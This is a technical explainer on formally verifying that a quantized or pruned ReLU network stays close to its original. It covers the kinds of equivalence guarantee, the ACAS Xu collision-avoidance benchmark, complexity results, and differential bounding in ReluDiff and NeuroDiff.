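# Proving that a compressed neural network behaves like the original

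## What a certificate of equivalence compares

Equivalence verification is a branch of formal verification that compares two neural networks, whereas most neural network verification checks one network against a written specification. It is usually used when a network has been compressed. Engineers train and test or verify a network on large machines, then shrink it to fit the memory and power limits of an aircraft computer, a car or a sensor. The smaller network computes a different function, so the earlier tests and proofs apply only to the original. A certificate of equivalence is a proof, nearly always produced by a computer program, that the two functions stay close to each other on a stated set of inputs.

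A certificate of equivalence compares the reference network f, which is the original and already trusted, with the compressed network f′, which is smaller and goes onto the device. The next section distinguishes several senses in which the two can be "close". The simplest is ε-equivalence, which means that every output of f′ lies within a tolerance ε of the corresponding output of f.

### ReLU networks

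Most of the work on equivalence concerns feed-forward networks with ReLU activations, in which numbers pass through a fixed sequence of layers and never loop back. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) defines a layer as two steps. The first is an affine step, which multiplies the layer's input vector x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b, giving Wx + b. The second applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, x), which replaces each negative entry with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The ReLU steps divide the input space into pieces with a different affine formula on each, whereas without them a single affine formula would describe the whole network.

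A network small enough to check by hand can borrow its weights from an example by Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂) − max(0, 1.1x₁ + 1.0x₂)

At the input (5, 3) the first neuron gives 9.5 − 6.3 = 3.2, the second gives 5.5 + 3 = 8.5, and the output is −5.3. Paulsen and Wang's way of compressing their example is to round each weight to the nearest whole number, which here yields

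f′(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂).

The same input now gives 4 − 8 = −4, so the two networks differ by 1.3 at that point.

### Quantization and pruning

Rounding to whole numbers is a crude form of quantization, which means storing a network's numbers in fewer bits. In a common scheme, the engineer picks a step size s, called the scale, then divides each weight w by s and rounds the result to the nearest integer. Integers too large for the available bits are clipped to the largest that fits, which in the symmetric version is ±127 for 8 bits and ±7 for 4 bits. The device stores the integer q = clip(round(w/s)), which represents the weight s·q.

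Suppose a layer's largest weight has size 2.1 and another of its weights is 1.9. With 8 bits, the scale is s = 2.1/127 ≈ 0.0165, the quotient 114.9 rounds to 115, and the stored weight is about 1.902. With 4 bits, s = 2.1/7 = 0.3, the quotient 6.33 rounds to 6, and the stored weight is 1.8. The error grows from under 0.002 to 0.1. Weights can also be clipped if the engineer chooses a smaller scale to store the many small weights more precisely. At 4 bits and s = 0.25, both 1.9 and 2.1 round to 8, which exceeds the maximum of 7, so both are stored as 7 × 0.25 = 1.75. Rounding alone changes a weight by at most half a step, but clipping has no such limit.

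The bit width therefore doesn't fully specify the compressed network. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed a 421-million-parameter model that picks one of several named options for a text, and counted how many of its choices changed. At 4 bits, using one scale per weight matrix changed 76% of the choices, one per channel changed 9.6%, and one per group of 32 weights changed 5.5%. Many schemes also quantize activations, the numbers that flow from layer to layer. One 8-bit scheme built into a standard software library changed 30% of the choices, almost all because of one layer. A certificate for "the 8-bit version" of a network would thus be meaningless until someone specifies the scales and the layers they apply to.

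Pruning removes parts of the network, either by setting single weights to zero, which leaves the layers' shape intact, or by deleting whole neurons, which makes a layer narrower. Deleted neurons are harder to handle for methods that pair each neuron of f with its counterpart in f′, so *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) replaces them with dummy neurons whose value is always zero. In the small example, zeroing the weight 1.0 in the second neuron shifts the output by exactly x₂ wherever both versions of that neuron are active.

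Pruned networks are often retrained so that the remaining weights make up for the missing ones. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, removed 2% of a network's connections at a time, smallest weights first, and retrained after each cut. With 60% of the connections gone, the network's rate of wrong advice had doubled, and the changes in its advice were scattered over the whole input space. Retraining can alter every remaining weight, so a proof has to start from the final weights of f′ and cannot assume that the two networks differ only in the pruned connections.

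### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Developers usually defend a compressed network by citing its accuracy on a test set. But two classifiers that are each right on 900 of 1,000 test inputs may fail on the same 100 inputs or on two entirely different sets of 100, in which case they disagree on 200 inputs despite having identical accuracy. *HiFA4* (2026) expresses the change in accuracy as (helps − hurts)/N, where N is the number of test inputs, "helps" counts the wrong answers that compression corrected, and "hurts" counts the right answers that it spoiled. Equal numbers of helps and hurts therefore leave accuracy unchanged. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah and colleagues (2026) arrange the same counts in a two-by-two table (both networks right, only the original right, only the compressed one right, neither right) and point out that the two accuracies determine only the table's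 row and column totals.

This cancelling happens in practice. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) devised a way to identify images that pruned and unpruned networks typically label differently, without needing the correct labels. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressed language models changed answers from right to wrong and from wrong to right in similar proportion, and named these changes "flips". *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that an 8-bit build of one decision model changed 183 decisions, or 0.59%, with no measurable change in accuracy. Some of those flips probably weren't caused by changes to the weights, because changing only the inference engine or batch size flipped between 66 and 75 decisions on the same model. A 4-bit build of a second model, with 27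 billion parameters, changed 1,000 decisions, also with no measurable change in accuracy. Causes other than the weights changed at most 156 decisions on that model.

Counting flips is better than comparing accuracies, but the count depends on which inputs the tester chose. Khan and Tiwari's 4-bit rounding with grouped scales changed 4.3% of decisions on items like those in the model's training data and 21.4% on public benchmark questions unlike them. The model was close to guessing on the benchmark questions, so many of its choices there were probably near-ties that a slight change could reverse. Still, a tester who measured only the familiar items would have underestimated the flip rate on the benchmark questions by a factor of about five.

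### Proving a claim for every input

A certificate replaces the sample with an input region, the set of inputs its guarantee covers. The region is usually a box, with a range for each input variable. For the small example, we use the box from Paulsen and colleagues, with x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5, and ask whether f and f′ are ε-equivalent on it for ε = 1.5.

A tester might try (4, 1), (5, 3) and (4, 5), where the outputs differ by 0.9, 1.3 and 0.4, all within the tolerance. But at (6, 5), f gives −10.7 and f′ gives −9. This difference of 1.7 exceeds the tolerance, so this single counterexample refutes the claim. Passing tests could not have proved the claim, because the box contains infinitely many points.

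The claim is true for ε = 1.7, and the proof divides the box into three regions according to where the first neuron is active (its input is positive). The second neuron is active everywhere in the box in both networks, and its rounding adds exactly 0.1x₁ to the difference. Where the first neuron is also active in both networks, its rounding adds 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, so the total difference is 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, which peaks at 1.7 in the corner (6, 5). The difference is at most about 1.6 in the strip where the first neuron is active only in f′, and at most 0.5 where it outputs zero in both networks.

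This was easy because only one neuron in each network switches on and off inside the box. With n such neurons, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observe in *Reluplex*, the number of cases a naive approach must check can reach 2ⁿ. Better search methods usually avoid most of these cases, but no known algorithm is fast on every instance, because finding a violation of ε-equivalence is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

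A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. Many practical tools are sound but not complete. They compute a set that contains every possible difference between the two networks' outputs, and usually some impossible ones. If the whole set lies within ε, the claim holds. If it does not, the cause may be a real counterexample or imprecision in the calculation, which is why Paulsen and colleagues' tool can return "unknown" as well as "verified" or "falsified".

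A verification method that is sound in theory can also become unsound when implemented. Katz and colleagues built their solver on ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors can accumulate, and they acknowledge that their safeguards do not guarantee soundness.

### ACAS Xu, the running example

Research on equivalence often uses one family of networks, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. Seven quantities determine the advisory: the distance and angle to the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

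The original system uses a lookup table rather than a neural network. Its designers modelled an encounter as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty and computed a score for every advisory in every situation on a grid. The full table of scores took hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning out the grid shrank the table 180-fold, to 120 million situations with five scores each, but that still needs over 2 GB. Julian and colleagues give a target of under 120 MB for older avionics hardware. In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space, but warned of "significant certification concerns" (*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

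That single network took 50 times as long to evaluate as a table lookup. The 2018 paper therefore replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until loss of separation and five previous advisories. Each small network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. In the 2018 paper, these networks have six hidden layers of 45 neurons each. The versions that Katz and colleagues verified, which became the standard benchmark, have six hidden layers of 50.

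Published descriptions also differ on how scores determine the advisory. In both papers by Julian and his co-authors, the advisory with the highest score is selected. In the benchmark networks, the one with the lowest score is selected. The lowest score also determines the advisory in the tables that Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) used in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, because those tables store expected costs.

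| Representation | Contents | Size | Advisory chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinned table (Julian and colleagues) | 120 million situations, 600 million scores | over 2 GB | highest score |
| Single network (Julian and colleagues) | about 600,000 parameters | 2.4 MB | highest score |
| 45 benchmark networks (Katz and colleagues) | 300 hidden neurons each | under 3 MB in total | lowest score |
| Five later tables (Boniol and colleagues) | about 90 million situations each | 944 MB each | lowest expected cost |

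Verification tools for classifiers commonly assume that the highest output marks the chosen class. In the benchmark networks, the lowest output marks the best advisory, so anyone who gives them to such a tool has to reverse the signs of the outputs first. Otherwise the tool will compare the two networks' worst-scoring advisories.

Quantizing or pruning a benchmark network is thus a second compression, and the first was already lossy. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with their tables, point by point. The networks matched the tables on 92% to 99% of the situations where the table advises "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of those where it advises a turn. The five tables together cover far more situations than the 2018 table, so some of the mismatch may come from a change of table. Either way, proving that f′ stays close to f does not change the distance between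 f and the table.

### What makes the reference network trustworthy

Engineers sometimes call the reference network a "certified baseline", which can mean at least three things. The weakest meaning is that somebody has tested the network. Julian and colleagues tested the 45 networks in 10 million simulated encounters and found that near mid-air collisions were slightly less common than with the table, though reversals of advice were a little more common. Katz and colleagues judged that an earlier 1.5 million simulations were not enough to rule out faulty behaviour in a continuous function, for the same reason that three test points were not enough above.

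The phrase can also mean that somebody has formally verified the network. Such a proof covers only particular properties on particular regions of the input space, for instance that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead within certain ranges.

A third meaning is approval by a regulator, which is a matter of law and procedure as much as of mathematics. In 2018 Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics unprecedented. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* holds that network approximations cannot be certified for aircraft unless exhaustive verification shows that they are safe. Boniol and colleagues describe the lookup tables as "certified", yet four of the ten properties they took from Katz and colleagues fail on at least one of the five tables. Part of that conflict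 may arise because Katz and colleagues had checked several of the properties on a single network, while Boniol and colleagues checked them on all the tables.

Whichever meaning applies, an equivalent network has the reference network's faults as well as its merits. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed the benchmark networks in closed loop, where each advisory changes the aircraft's course and so the next input, and found the system unsafe. A compressed copy with the same outputs, certified at ε = 0, would lead to the same collisions.

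## Choosing the guarantee to prove

Before running a verification tool, an engineer has to decide what "close" means and on which inputs the two networks must be close. Both choices depend on how the outputs will be used. The size of the error matters when a network sets a steering angle, but an image classifier's scores can change by any amount as long as the label stays the same.

### ε-equivalence

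Two networks f and f′ are ε-equivalent on an input region X if

maxᵢ |fᵢ(x) − f′ᵢ(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X,

where fᵢ is the i-th output. In words, no output of the compressed network strays from the original's by more than ε anywhere in the region. A typical guarantee would read: "For every encounter in this box, each of the five scores from the 8-bit network is within 0.05 of the original score." This suits controllers and other networks whose output is a quantity, because the designer of the surrounding system can treat ε like a measurement error.

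Definitions differ in how they measure the gap between the two output vectors. If each of five outputs shifts by 0.05, the largest shift is 0.05, but the Euclidean length of the difference is 0.11 and the sum of the shifts is 0.25. A certificate must specify the measure as well as the bound. It must also cover every output that matters. Teuber and colleagues found that the code of NeuroDiff, a successor to ReluDiff, bounds only one output, usually the one for the predicted class.

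A value of ε also means little without the scale of the outputs. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) used ε = 0.05 for ACAS Xu networks but ε = 15 for a network that recognizes handwritten digits.

### Top-1 equivalence

Two classifiers are Top-1 equivalent on X if

argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ f′ᵢ(x) for every x in X,

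where argmax picks out the position of the largest output. In words, both networks choose the same class for every input in the region. For example: "Whatever values these 15 pixels take, both networks read the image as a 7." This suits classifiers whose scores nobody uses once the class is known.

Two networks can be ε-equivalent for a small ε without being Top-1 equivalent. If f gives the scores (1.00, 0.98) and f′ gives (0.98, 1.00), each score differs by 0.02, but f predicts class 1 and f′ predicts class 2. Networks can also predict the same class with very different scores. For example, (3, 1) and (13, 11) differ by 10 in each position, but both give class 1. Teuber and colleagues found digit-reading networks for which one property held and the other did not on the same input region.

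ε-equivalence does protect the class wherever f's best score leads the runner-up by more than 2ε, since the best score can fall by at most ε and the runner-up can rise by at most ε. In the example above the lead is 0.02, so only an ε below 0.01 would have ruled out the switch.

Top-1 equivalence is hardest to satisfy near a decision boundary, where f's two best scores are equal. If two networks agree on the class throughout a region, every boundary inside it must lie in exactly the same place for both. Compression usually moves a boundary at least slightly, and any input between the old position and the new one is a counterexample.

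ACAS Xu has features of both a controller and a classifier. Its designers trained the networks to reproduce numerical scores, and Teuber and his co-authors test them for ε-equivalence at ε = 0.05 in both papers. But the aircraft receives only the best-scoring advisory, and a certificate at ε = 0.05 does not rule out a different advisory where the two best scores are within 0.1 of each other.

### δ-Top-1 equivalence

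One way to relax Top-1 equivalence is to exempt the inputs on which the reference network is itself unsure. Many classifiers report a confidence, which they compute from their scores z with the softmax function:

softmaxᵢ(z) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Softmax converts scores into positive confidences that add up to 1. The scores (1.00, 0.98) give a confidence of 0.505 in class 1. The scores (3, 1) and (13, 11) both give 0.88, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

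In their 2024 paper, Teuber and colleagues define f′ as δ-Top-1 equivalent to f on X if

argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ f′ᵢ(x) for every x in X with maxᵢ softmaxᵢ(f(x)) ≥ δ,

where δ is a threshold between ½ and 1. In words, the compressed network has to choose the same class whenever the original is confident enough. For example: "Whenever the original is at least 90% confident about the type of a particle jet, the pruned network names the same type." This suits a classifier with a fallback for doubtful cases, such as a human reviewer.

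The threshold applies only to f. The compressed network f′ must choose the same class as f, but may do so with any confidence. This asymmetry makes the property easier to prove than plain Top-1 equivalence, as a later section explains. Teuber and colleagues justify relying on f's confidence because the engineer already trusts f. However, an engineer can trust a network's classifications without trusting its confidence. Doubling the scores (3, 1) to (6, 2) changes no classification but raises the confidence from 0.88 to 0.98. If f is underconfident, the certificate covers few inputs because few reach the threshold. If f is confidently wrong about an input, f′ has to repeat the mistake to satisfy the property.

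Raising δ makes a proof easier but shrinks the set of inputs it covers. Some networks in the 2024 paper passed only at δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which the paper calls "an extremely limited guarantee". The property also fits ACAS Xu poorly, because ACAS Xu scores are not meant to pass through a softmax and the resulting "confidence" would have no clear meaning.

### Similarity with coverage γ

Another relaxation keeps the tolerance ε and permits exceptions on a limited share of the region. Li and colleagues give two versions. In the version based on volume, X must contain a subset C such that

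vol(C) / vol(X) ≥ γ and |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every x in C.

In the version based on probability, the inputs x follow a stated distribution D, and the condition is

P(|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε) ≥ γ.

The guarantee is that the two networks differ by no more than the tolerance on at least a share γ of the inputs. For example, they might differ by at most 0.05 on at least 99% of the input box by volume. The two versions of the guarantee are equivalent if every input in X is equally likely.

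Li and colleagues argue that strict ε-equivalence doesn't measure how often a compressed network exceeds the tolerance, which matters for risk. A network that exceeds it on 0.5% of inputs and one that exceeds it on 10% both fail the strict test. An engineer with a risk budget, meaning a permitted rate of deviations, might accept the first network and reject the second.

The two-input example from the previous section shows the weakness of measuring coverage by volume. The claim failed there for ε = 1.5 because f and f′ differ by 1.7 at the corner (6, 5) of the box. The difference exceeds 1.5 only in a patch near that corner that makes up about 11.5% of the box, so the claim "ε = 1.5 with coverage γ = 0.88" is true. But the patch includes every point with x₁ above 5.5 and x₂ above 4, so a device that always operated in that region would exceed the tolerance on every input.

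The probabilistic version avoids this problem if D describes the inputs the device will receive, but the engineer often doesn't know what those will be. In either version, f′ can be wrong by any amount on the exceptions. Exceptions may also come in runs, because an aircraft that enters a patch of them can stay there for several advisories.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

The word "confidence" has three meanings in this literature, and a claim of "99% confidence" could refer to any of them.

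Softmax confidence, which the phrase "with Confidence" in the title of the 2024 paper by Teuber and colleagues refers to, describes one network's output on one input. At δ = 0.99, their guarantee holds for every input it covers, but those inputs may be a small part of the region.

Coverage (γ) is the share of the input region on which the tolerance holds, so γ = 0.99 means that it holds on 99% of the region. Li and colleagues call γ a "confidence level", but they derive it from bounds on the two networks and a probability inequality (Bernstein's), without testing random inputs.

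Sampling confidence, written 1 − α, is the reliability of a test that uses randomly drawn inputs to bound how often two networks disagree. The sample may be unrepresentative, and α limits the probability that the resulting bound is wrong. For example, a test with α = 0.001 might find that the networks disagree on at most 1% of encounters, and if the test were repeated with new samples, its bound would be wrong at most once in 1,000 repetitions on average.

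All three can appear in a single claim: "With 99.9% sampling confidence, the two networks differ by at most 0.05 on at least 99% of the inputs where the original's softmax confidence is at least 0.9." If any of these numbers is missing, a reader cannot tell what the claim guarantees.

### How large a region to cover

The choice of input region matters as much as the choice of property. Many published proofs cover a small ball of radius r around a known input x₀, which contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most r. One benchmark, which Teuber and colleagues took from Paulsen and colleagues, has 100 images of digits with 784 pixels each, and every pixel may change by between 3 and 6 units. In another version, 15 to 24 selected pixels vary freely and the others stay fixed. Li and colleagues instead look for the certified radius, the largest r for which a given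 ε and γ hold around x₀.

Teuber and colleagues criticise such small regions, drawing on Geng and colleagues' argument that a ball around a data point need not correspond to anything meaningful. A deployed network will almost never receive an input that close to one of the 100 test images, so certificates for all 100 can leave most of its real inputs uncovered.

A guarantee over a box of plausible inputs covers more. For networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider from 16 measurements, Teuber and colleagues used boxes that let each measurement vary from its average by up to a set distance, between 0.1 and 3 standard deviations. The share of real inputs in such a box is easy to overestimate. If the 16 measurements were independent and normally distributed, a box of one standard deviation would include 68% of the values of each measurement but only 0.2% of the jets.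 A box of three standard deviations would include 96% of the jets. Real measurements are usually correlated, which changes these shares and also means that the box contains combinations that never occur. A counterexample among those combinations makes the proof fail, even though the network would never receive that input in use.

The largest set of inputs a guarantee can cover is the whole input domain. This is a natural choice for ACAS Xu, where each of the five inputs has a physical range. For images, the whole domain would consist mostly of patterns that no camera produces.

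One defence of small balls is that strict guarantees rarely hold on larger regions. Teuber and colleagues argue that pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere, so Top-1 equivalence on a large region is typically impossible. Their experiment supports this, since even the weaker δ-Top-1 property usually failed. They tested 40 pruned and retrained jet classifiers, each with five box sizes and eight thresholds, and found genuine counterexamples in 1,427 of the 1,600 cases.

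Seventeen of those 40 classifiers make the result look worse than it is, because their accuracy had dropped from about 75% to below 60% and no engineer would deploy them. But they account for at most 680 of the counterexamples, so the 23 classifiers that kept their accuracy must have failed in at least 747 of their 920 cases. An engineer who wants a guarantee for a large region should expect to relax the property, through either δ or γ.

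### How hard the check is

Teuber and colleagues proved in 2021 that deciding whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is coNP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP.

The natural proof of a "no" is a counterexample, but its coordinates might take too many digits to write down. This was a gap in the 2021 argument, and Teuber and colleagues describe the repair in their 2024 paper. The short proof lists which ReLU neurons are active instead of giving an input. With that list fixed, both networks are affine, so linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method, finds the counterexample.

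In the 2024 paper, Teuber and colleagues also prove that Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete. They start from the problem, known to be hard, of deciding whether any input to a network g satisfies a given list of strict linear inequalities on g's inputs and outputs. They turn this into a question about two classifiers as follows.

1. The reference network f outputs g₁(x) + 1 and g₁(x) − 1, where g₁ is the first output of g. It therefore always chooses class 1.
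2. The other network, f′, first computes the left side minus the right side of every inequality, written so that a negative result means the inequality holds.
3. It then finds the largest of these results, d. ReLU neurons can do this, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).
4. Finally, f′ outputs d and −d, so it chooses class 2 exactly when d is negative, which means that x satisfies every inequality.

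The two classifiers disagree on an input exactly when that input solves the hard problem. Since f and f′ are not much larger than g and its inequalities, a fast test for Top-1 equivalence would also solve the hard problem quickly.

A small change to step 1 extends the argument to δ-Top-1 equivalence. If f outputs g₁(x) + ln(δ/(1 − δ)) and g₁(x), its softmax confidence in class 1 is always exactly δ, so the equivalence requirement applies to every input. Deciding whether the property holds is therefore coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP. Teuber and colleagues could not show that it belongs to coNP, because linear programming cannot represent the softmax function.

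Checking whether two networks are exactly equal, with no tolerance, is still hard in general. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that deciding whether two networks compute the same function takes polynomial time with one hidden layer but is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers that is two or more. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a polynomial-time test for three-layer networks whose architecture and weights meet certain restrictions.

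So unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every equivalence question in time polynomial in the size of the networks. A complete tool will take impractically long on some pairs, and a tool that always finishes quickly must sometimes return "unknown". These limits apply in the worst case. The two networks in the Top-1 proof have little in common, but a compressed network is usually very similar to its original, and practical tools exploit that similarity.

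Running times on real pairs of networks vary widely. In 2021, Teuber and colleagues compared each of two ACAS Xu networks with a retrained version and a smaller version at ε = 0.05. MILPEquiv, an earlier tool that passes the whole problem to an optimisation solver, ran out of time after three hours on three of the four pairs. Their own tool proved all four in 85 to 327 seconds. They also found that a smaller ε or a larger region lengthens the calculation, so asking for a stricter guarantee than the application needs adds unnecessary running time.

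### Matching the guarantee to the application

| What is known about the application | Guarantee to ask for | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses the output as a quantity and tolerates a known error | ε-equivalence on a box covering the operating range | The scale of the outputs and the measure of difference |
| Only the class matters, and the critical inputs lie in small, known regions | Top-1 equivalence on those regions | Whether a decision boundary crosses them |
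| Only the class matters, and a fallback handles doubtful inputs | δ-Top-1 equivalence on a large box, with δ no higher than the fallback's threshold | Whether the original's softmax confidence is reliable |
| The system tolerates a known rate of deviations, and the distribution of inputs is known | Similarity with coverage γ, measured by probability | How large the exceptions can be and whether they come in runs |
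| The system tolerates a known rate of deviations, but the distribution is unknown | Similarity with coverage γ, measured by volume | Where in the region the exceptions lie |
| Representative inputs are available, but the networks are too large for a proof | A bound on the rate of disagreement, with sampling confidence 1 − α | Whether the sample matches the inputs in use |

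## Bounding the output difference layer by layer

The obvious way to prove ε-equivalence is to bound each network's output separately and subtract one range from the other. Two networks with one neuron each show why this fails. For inputs x between −1 and 1, let

f(x) = 2·max(0, 1.03x + 1) and f′(x) = 2·max(0, x + 1).

The output of f lies between 0 and 4.06, and the output of f′ lies between 0 and 4. A verifier that uses only these ranges must allow for f = 0 with f′ = 4 and for f = 4.06 with f′ = 0, so its bound on f − f′ is [−4, 4.06]. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it ignores that both networks receive the same x. f is near 4.06 only when x is near 1, and there f′ is near 4, not 0.

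Differential verification tracks the difference between the two networks directly. Before the ReLU, the two neurons differ by 0.03x, which is at most 0.03 in size. A ReLU can narrow the gap between two numbers but cannot widen it, so the gap is still at most 0.03 after the ReLU. The output weight doubles the gap, so the output difference lies in [−0.06, 0.06]. The exact range is about [−0.058, 0.06].

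A more careful version of the naive method joins f and f′ into one large network that computes their difference from a single input, then runs an ordinary verifier on it. Paulsen and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a network, whose difference is zero everywhere. They used two verifiers designed for single networks. DeepPoly could not prove it however long it ran, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. Their own tool, ReluDiff, needed less than a second. A neuron is unstable if its input can be positive or negative within the region. The ordinary verifiers fail because they approximate each unstable neuron separately. Each approximation discards part of the link between the neuron's value and the network's input, so the two copies no longer cancel.

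### The affine step

A differential verifier pairs every neuron of f with its counterpart in f′ and works through both networks one layer at a time. Suppose the activations x enter a layer of f and the activations x′ enter the same layer of f′. The affine step computes Wx + b in f and W′x′ + b′ in f′. Adding and subtracting W′x gives

(Wx + b) − (W′x′ + b′) = (W − W′)x + W′(x − x′) + (b − b′).

The new difference is (W − W′) times the activation of f, plus W′ times the old difference, plus the difference in biases. The terms with W − W′ and b − b′ are the error that compressing this layer adds. The term with W′ carries forward the error from earlier layers. The difference starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. If the networks are identical, every term is therefore zero in every layer, which is why ReluDiff settles that test immediately.

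Teuber and colleagues use an equivalent form of this formula, (W − W′)x′ + W(x − x′) + (b − b′).

The verifier has only lower and upper bounds on x and on the old difference. Multiplying by a negative weight turns a lower bound into an upper bound, so the calculation has to swap the two wherever a weight is negative. The update formulas that Li and colleagues print for SimCert omit this swap, so anyone implementing them needs to add it.

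### The ReLU step

Let a be the number that enters a ReLU in f, a′ the number that enters its counterpart in f′, and d = a − a′ their difference. The verifier already has bounds on all three. It needs bounds on max(0, a) − max(0, a′).

Within the input region, a neuron can be active (its input is never negative), inactive (its input is never positive) or unstable. A pair of neurons can therefore be in nine states.

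| Neuron in f | Neuron in f′ | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 |
| active | active | d |
| active | inactive | a |
| inactive | active | −a′ |
| unstable | inactive | max(0, a) |
| inactive | unstable | −max(0, a′) |
| unstable | active | max(d, −a′) |
| active | unstable | min(d, a) |
| unstable | unstable | somewhere between 0 and d |

When both neurons are stable, the difference after the ReLU is affine, so the verifier adds no approximation error at this step. The entry for an unstable neuron in f and an active one in f′ follows from max(0, a) − a′ = max(−a′, a − a′). The entry for an active neuron in f and an unstable one in f′ follows from a similar rearrangement.

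When both neurons are unstable, no single formula gives the difference after the ReLU for every input, but the difference is still bounded. It cannot have the opposite sign to d, because a larger input to the ReLU never gives a smaller output. It also cannot exceed |d| in magnitude, because the output never changes by more than the input does.

The three tools below differ mainly in how they handle the five states with an unstable neuron.

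### ReluDiff: intervals

ReluDiff stores its bounds as symbolic intervals, whose endpoints are formulas in the network's inputs. This gives tighter bounds when two quantities depend on the same input. For x between −1 and 1, ordinary interval arithmetic puts 2.1x − 2x in [−4.1, 4.1], because it treats the two terms as unrelated. With symbolic intervals, the subtraction gives 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1].

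The tool keeps these formulas while both neurons of a pair are stable. When either is unstable, it usually has to replace a formula with its smallest or largest value, a step called concretization. The resulting interval is sound, but it can no longer cancel with other terms in later layers.

The two-input example from the first section is small enough to follow by hand. It compares f = max(0, 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂) − max(0, 1.1x₁ + 1.0x₂) with f′, which has the same weights rounded to whole numbers, for x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5.

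1. In the first pair of neurons, d = −0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which lies in [−1.1, −0.5].
2. Both neurons in that pair are unstable, so the difference after the ReLU lies between d and 0, and hence in [−1.1, 0].
3. In the second pair, d = 0.1x₁, which lies in [0.4, 0.6]. Both neurons are active, so the ReLU changes nothing.
4. The output subtracts the second neuron from the first, so f − f′ lies in [−1.7, −0.4].

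This is the exact range, so one pass proves ε-equivalence for ε = 1.7, which earlier required dividing the box into three regions. Bounding the networks separately with ordinary intervals and subtracting the bounds gives [−16.6, 14.9].

The bounds are looser for deeper networks. Paulsen and colleagues' original version of this example has a second hidden layer. For that version, subtracting the two output ranges can prove ε-equivalence only for ε of at least 25.76. The minimum is 21.36 with an ordinary symbolic analysis and 6.81 with ReluDiff's first pass.

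The published algorithm also computes looser bounds than necessary. When both neurons are unstable and d can have either sign, the algorithm sets one end of d's interval to the largest value the neuron in f′ can take, which may be far bigger than d. A footnote gives the tighter bound, which the authors say they had not proved when they submitted the paper.

### NeuroDiff: tilted bounds and added symbols

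NeuroDiff, which Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NEURODIFF*, present as the successor to ReluDiff, replaces many of the concretizations with linear formulas. Suppose both neurons are unstable and d ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. The difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and d, so an upper bound has to be at least as large as both 0 and d. The straight line that equals 0 at d = l and u at d = u meets this requirement:

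upper bound = u(d − l)/(u − l).

The matching lower bound equals l at d = l and 0 at d = u:

lower bound = −l(d − u)/(u − l).

These bounds are tilted planes when plotted over a and d, whereas ReluDiff's are horizontal. In Paulsen and Wang's example, the first neuron has weights 1.9 and −1.9, which compression rounds to 2 and −2, and both inputs range from −2 to 2. The difference before the ReLU is d = 0.1x₂ − 0.1x₁, which lies between −0.4 and 0.4. ReluDiff passes on that interval, which is 0.8 wide. NeuroDiff passes on 0.05x₂ − 0.05x₁ plus or minus 0.2. The extremes are the same, but NeuroDiff's interval for any particular input is only 0.4 wide, and the part that depends on x₁ and x₂ can still cancel in later layers.

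If one neuron of the pair is active, the bounds get tighter. When f′ is active, the difference is max(d, −a′), which is never less than d, so d is the lower bound. When f is active, d is the upper bound.

NeuroDiff's other improvement deals with the uncertainty that the tilted bounds leave. It can represent the difference at an unstable neuron with a new symbol, say x₃, and treat it as an extra input. Suppose x₃ lies in [−0.4, 0.4], the next layer contains the terms 3x₃ and 2x₃, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Bounding the two terms separately gives [−2, 2] for the output. Keeping the symbol gives 3x₃ − 2x₃ = x₃, which lies in [−0.4, 0.4].

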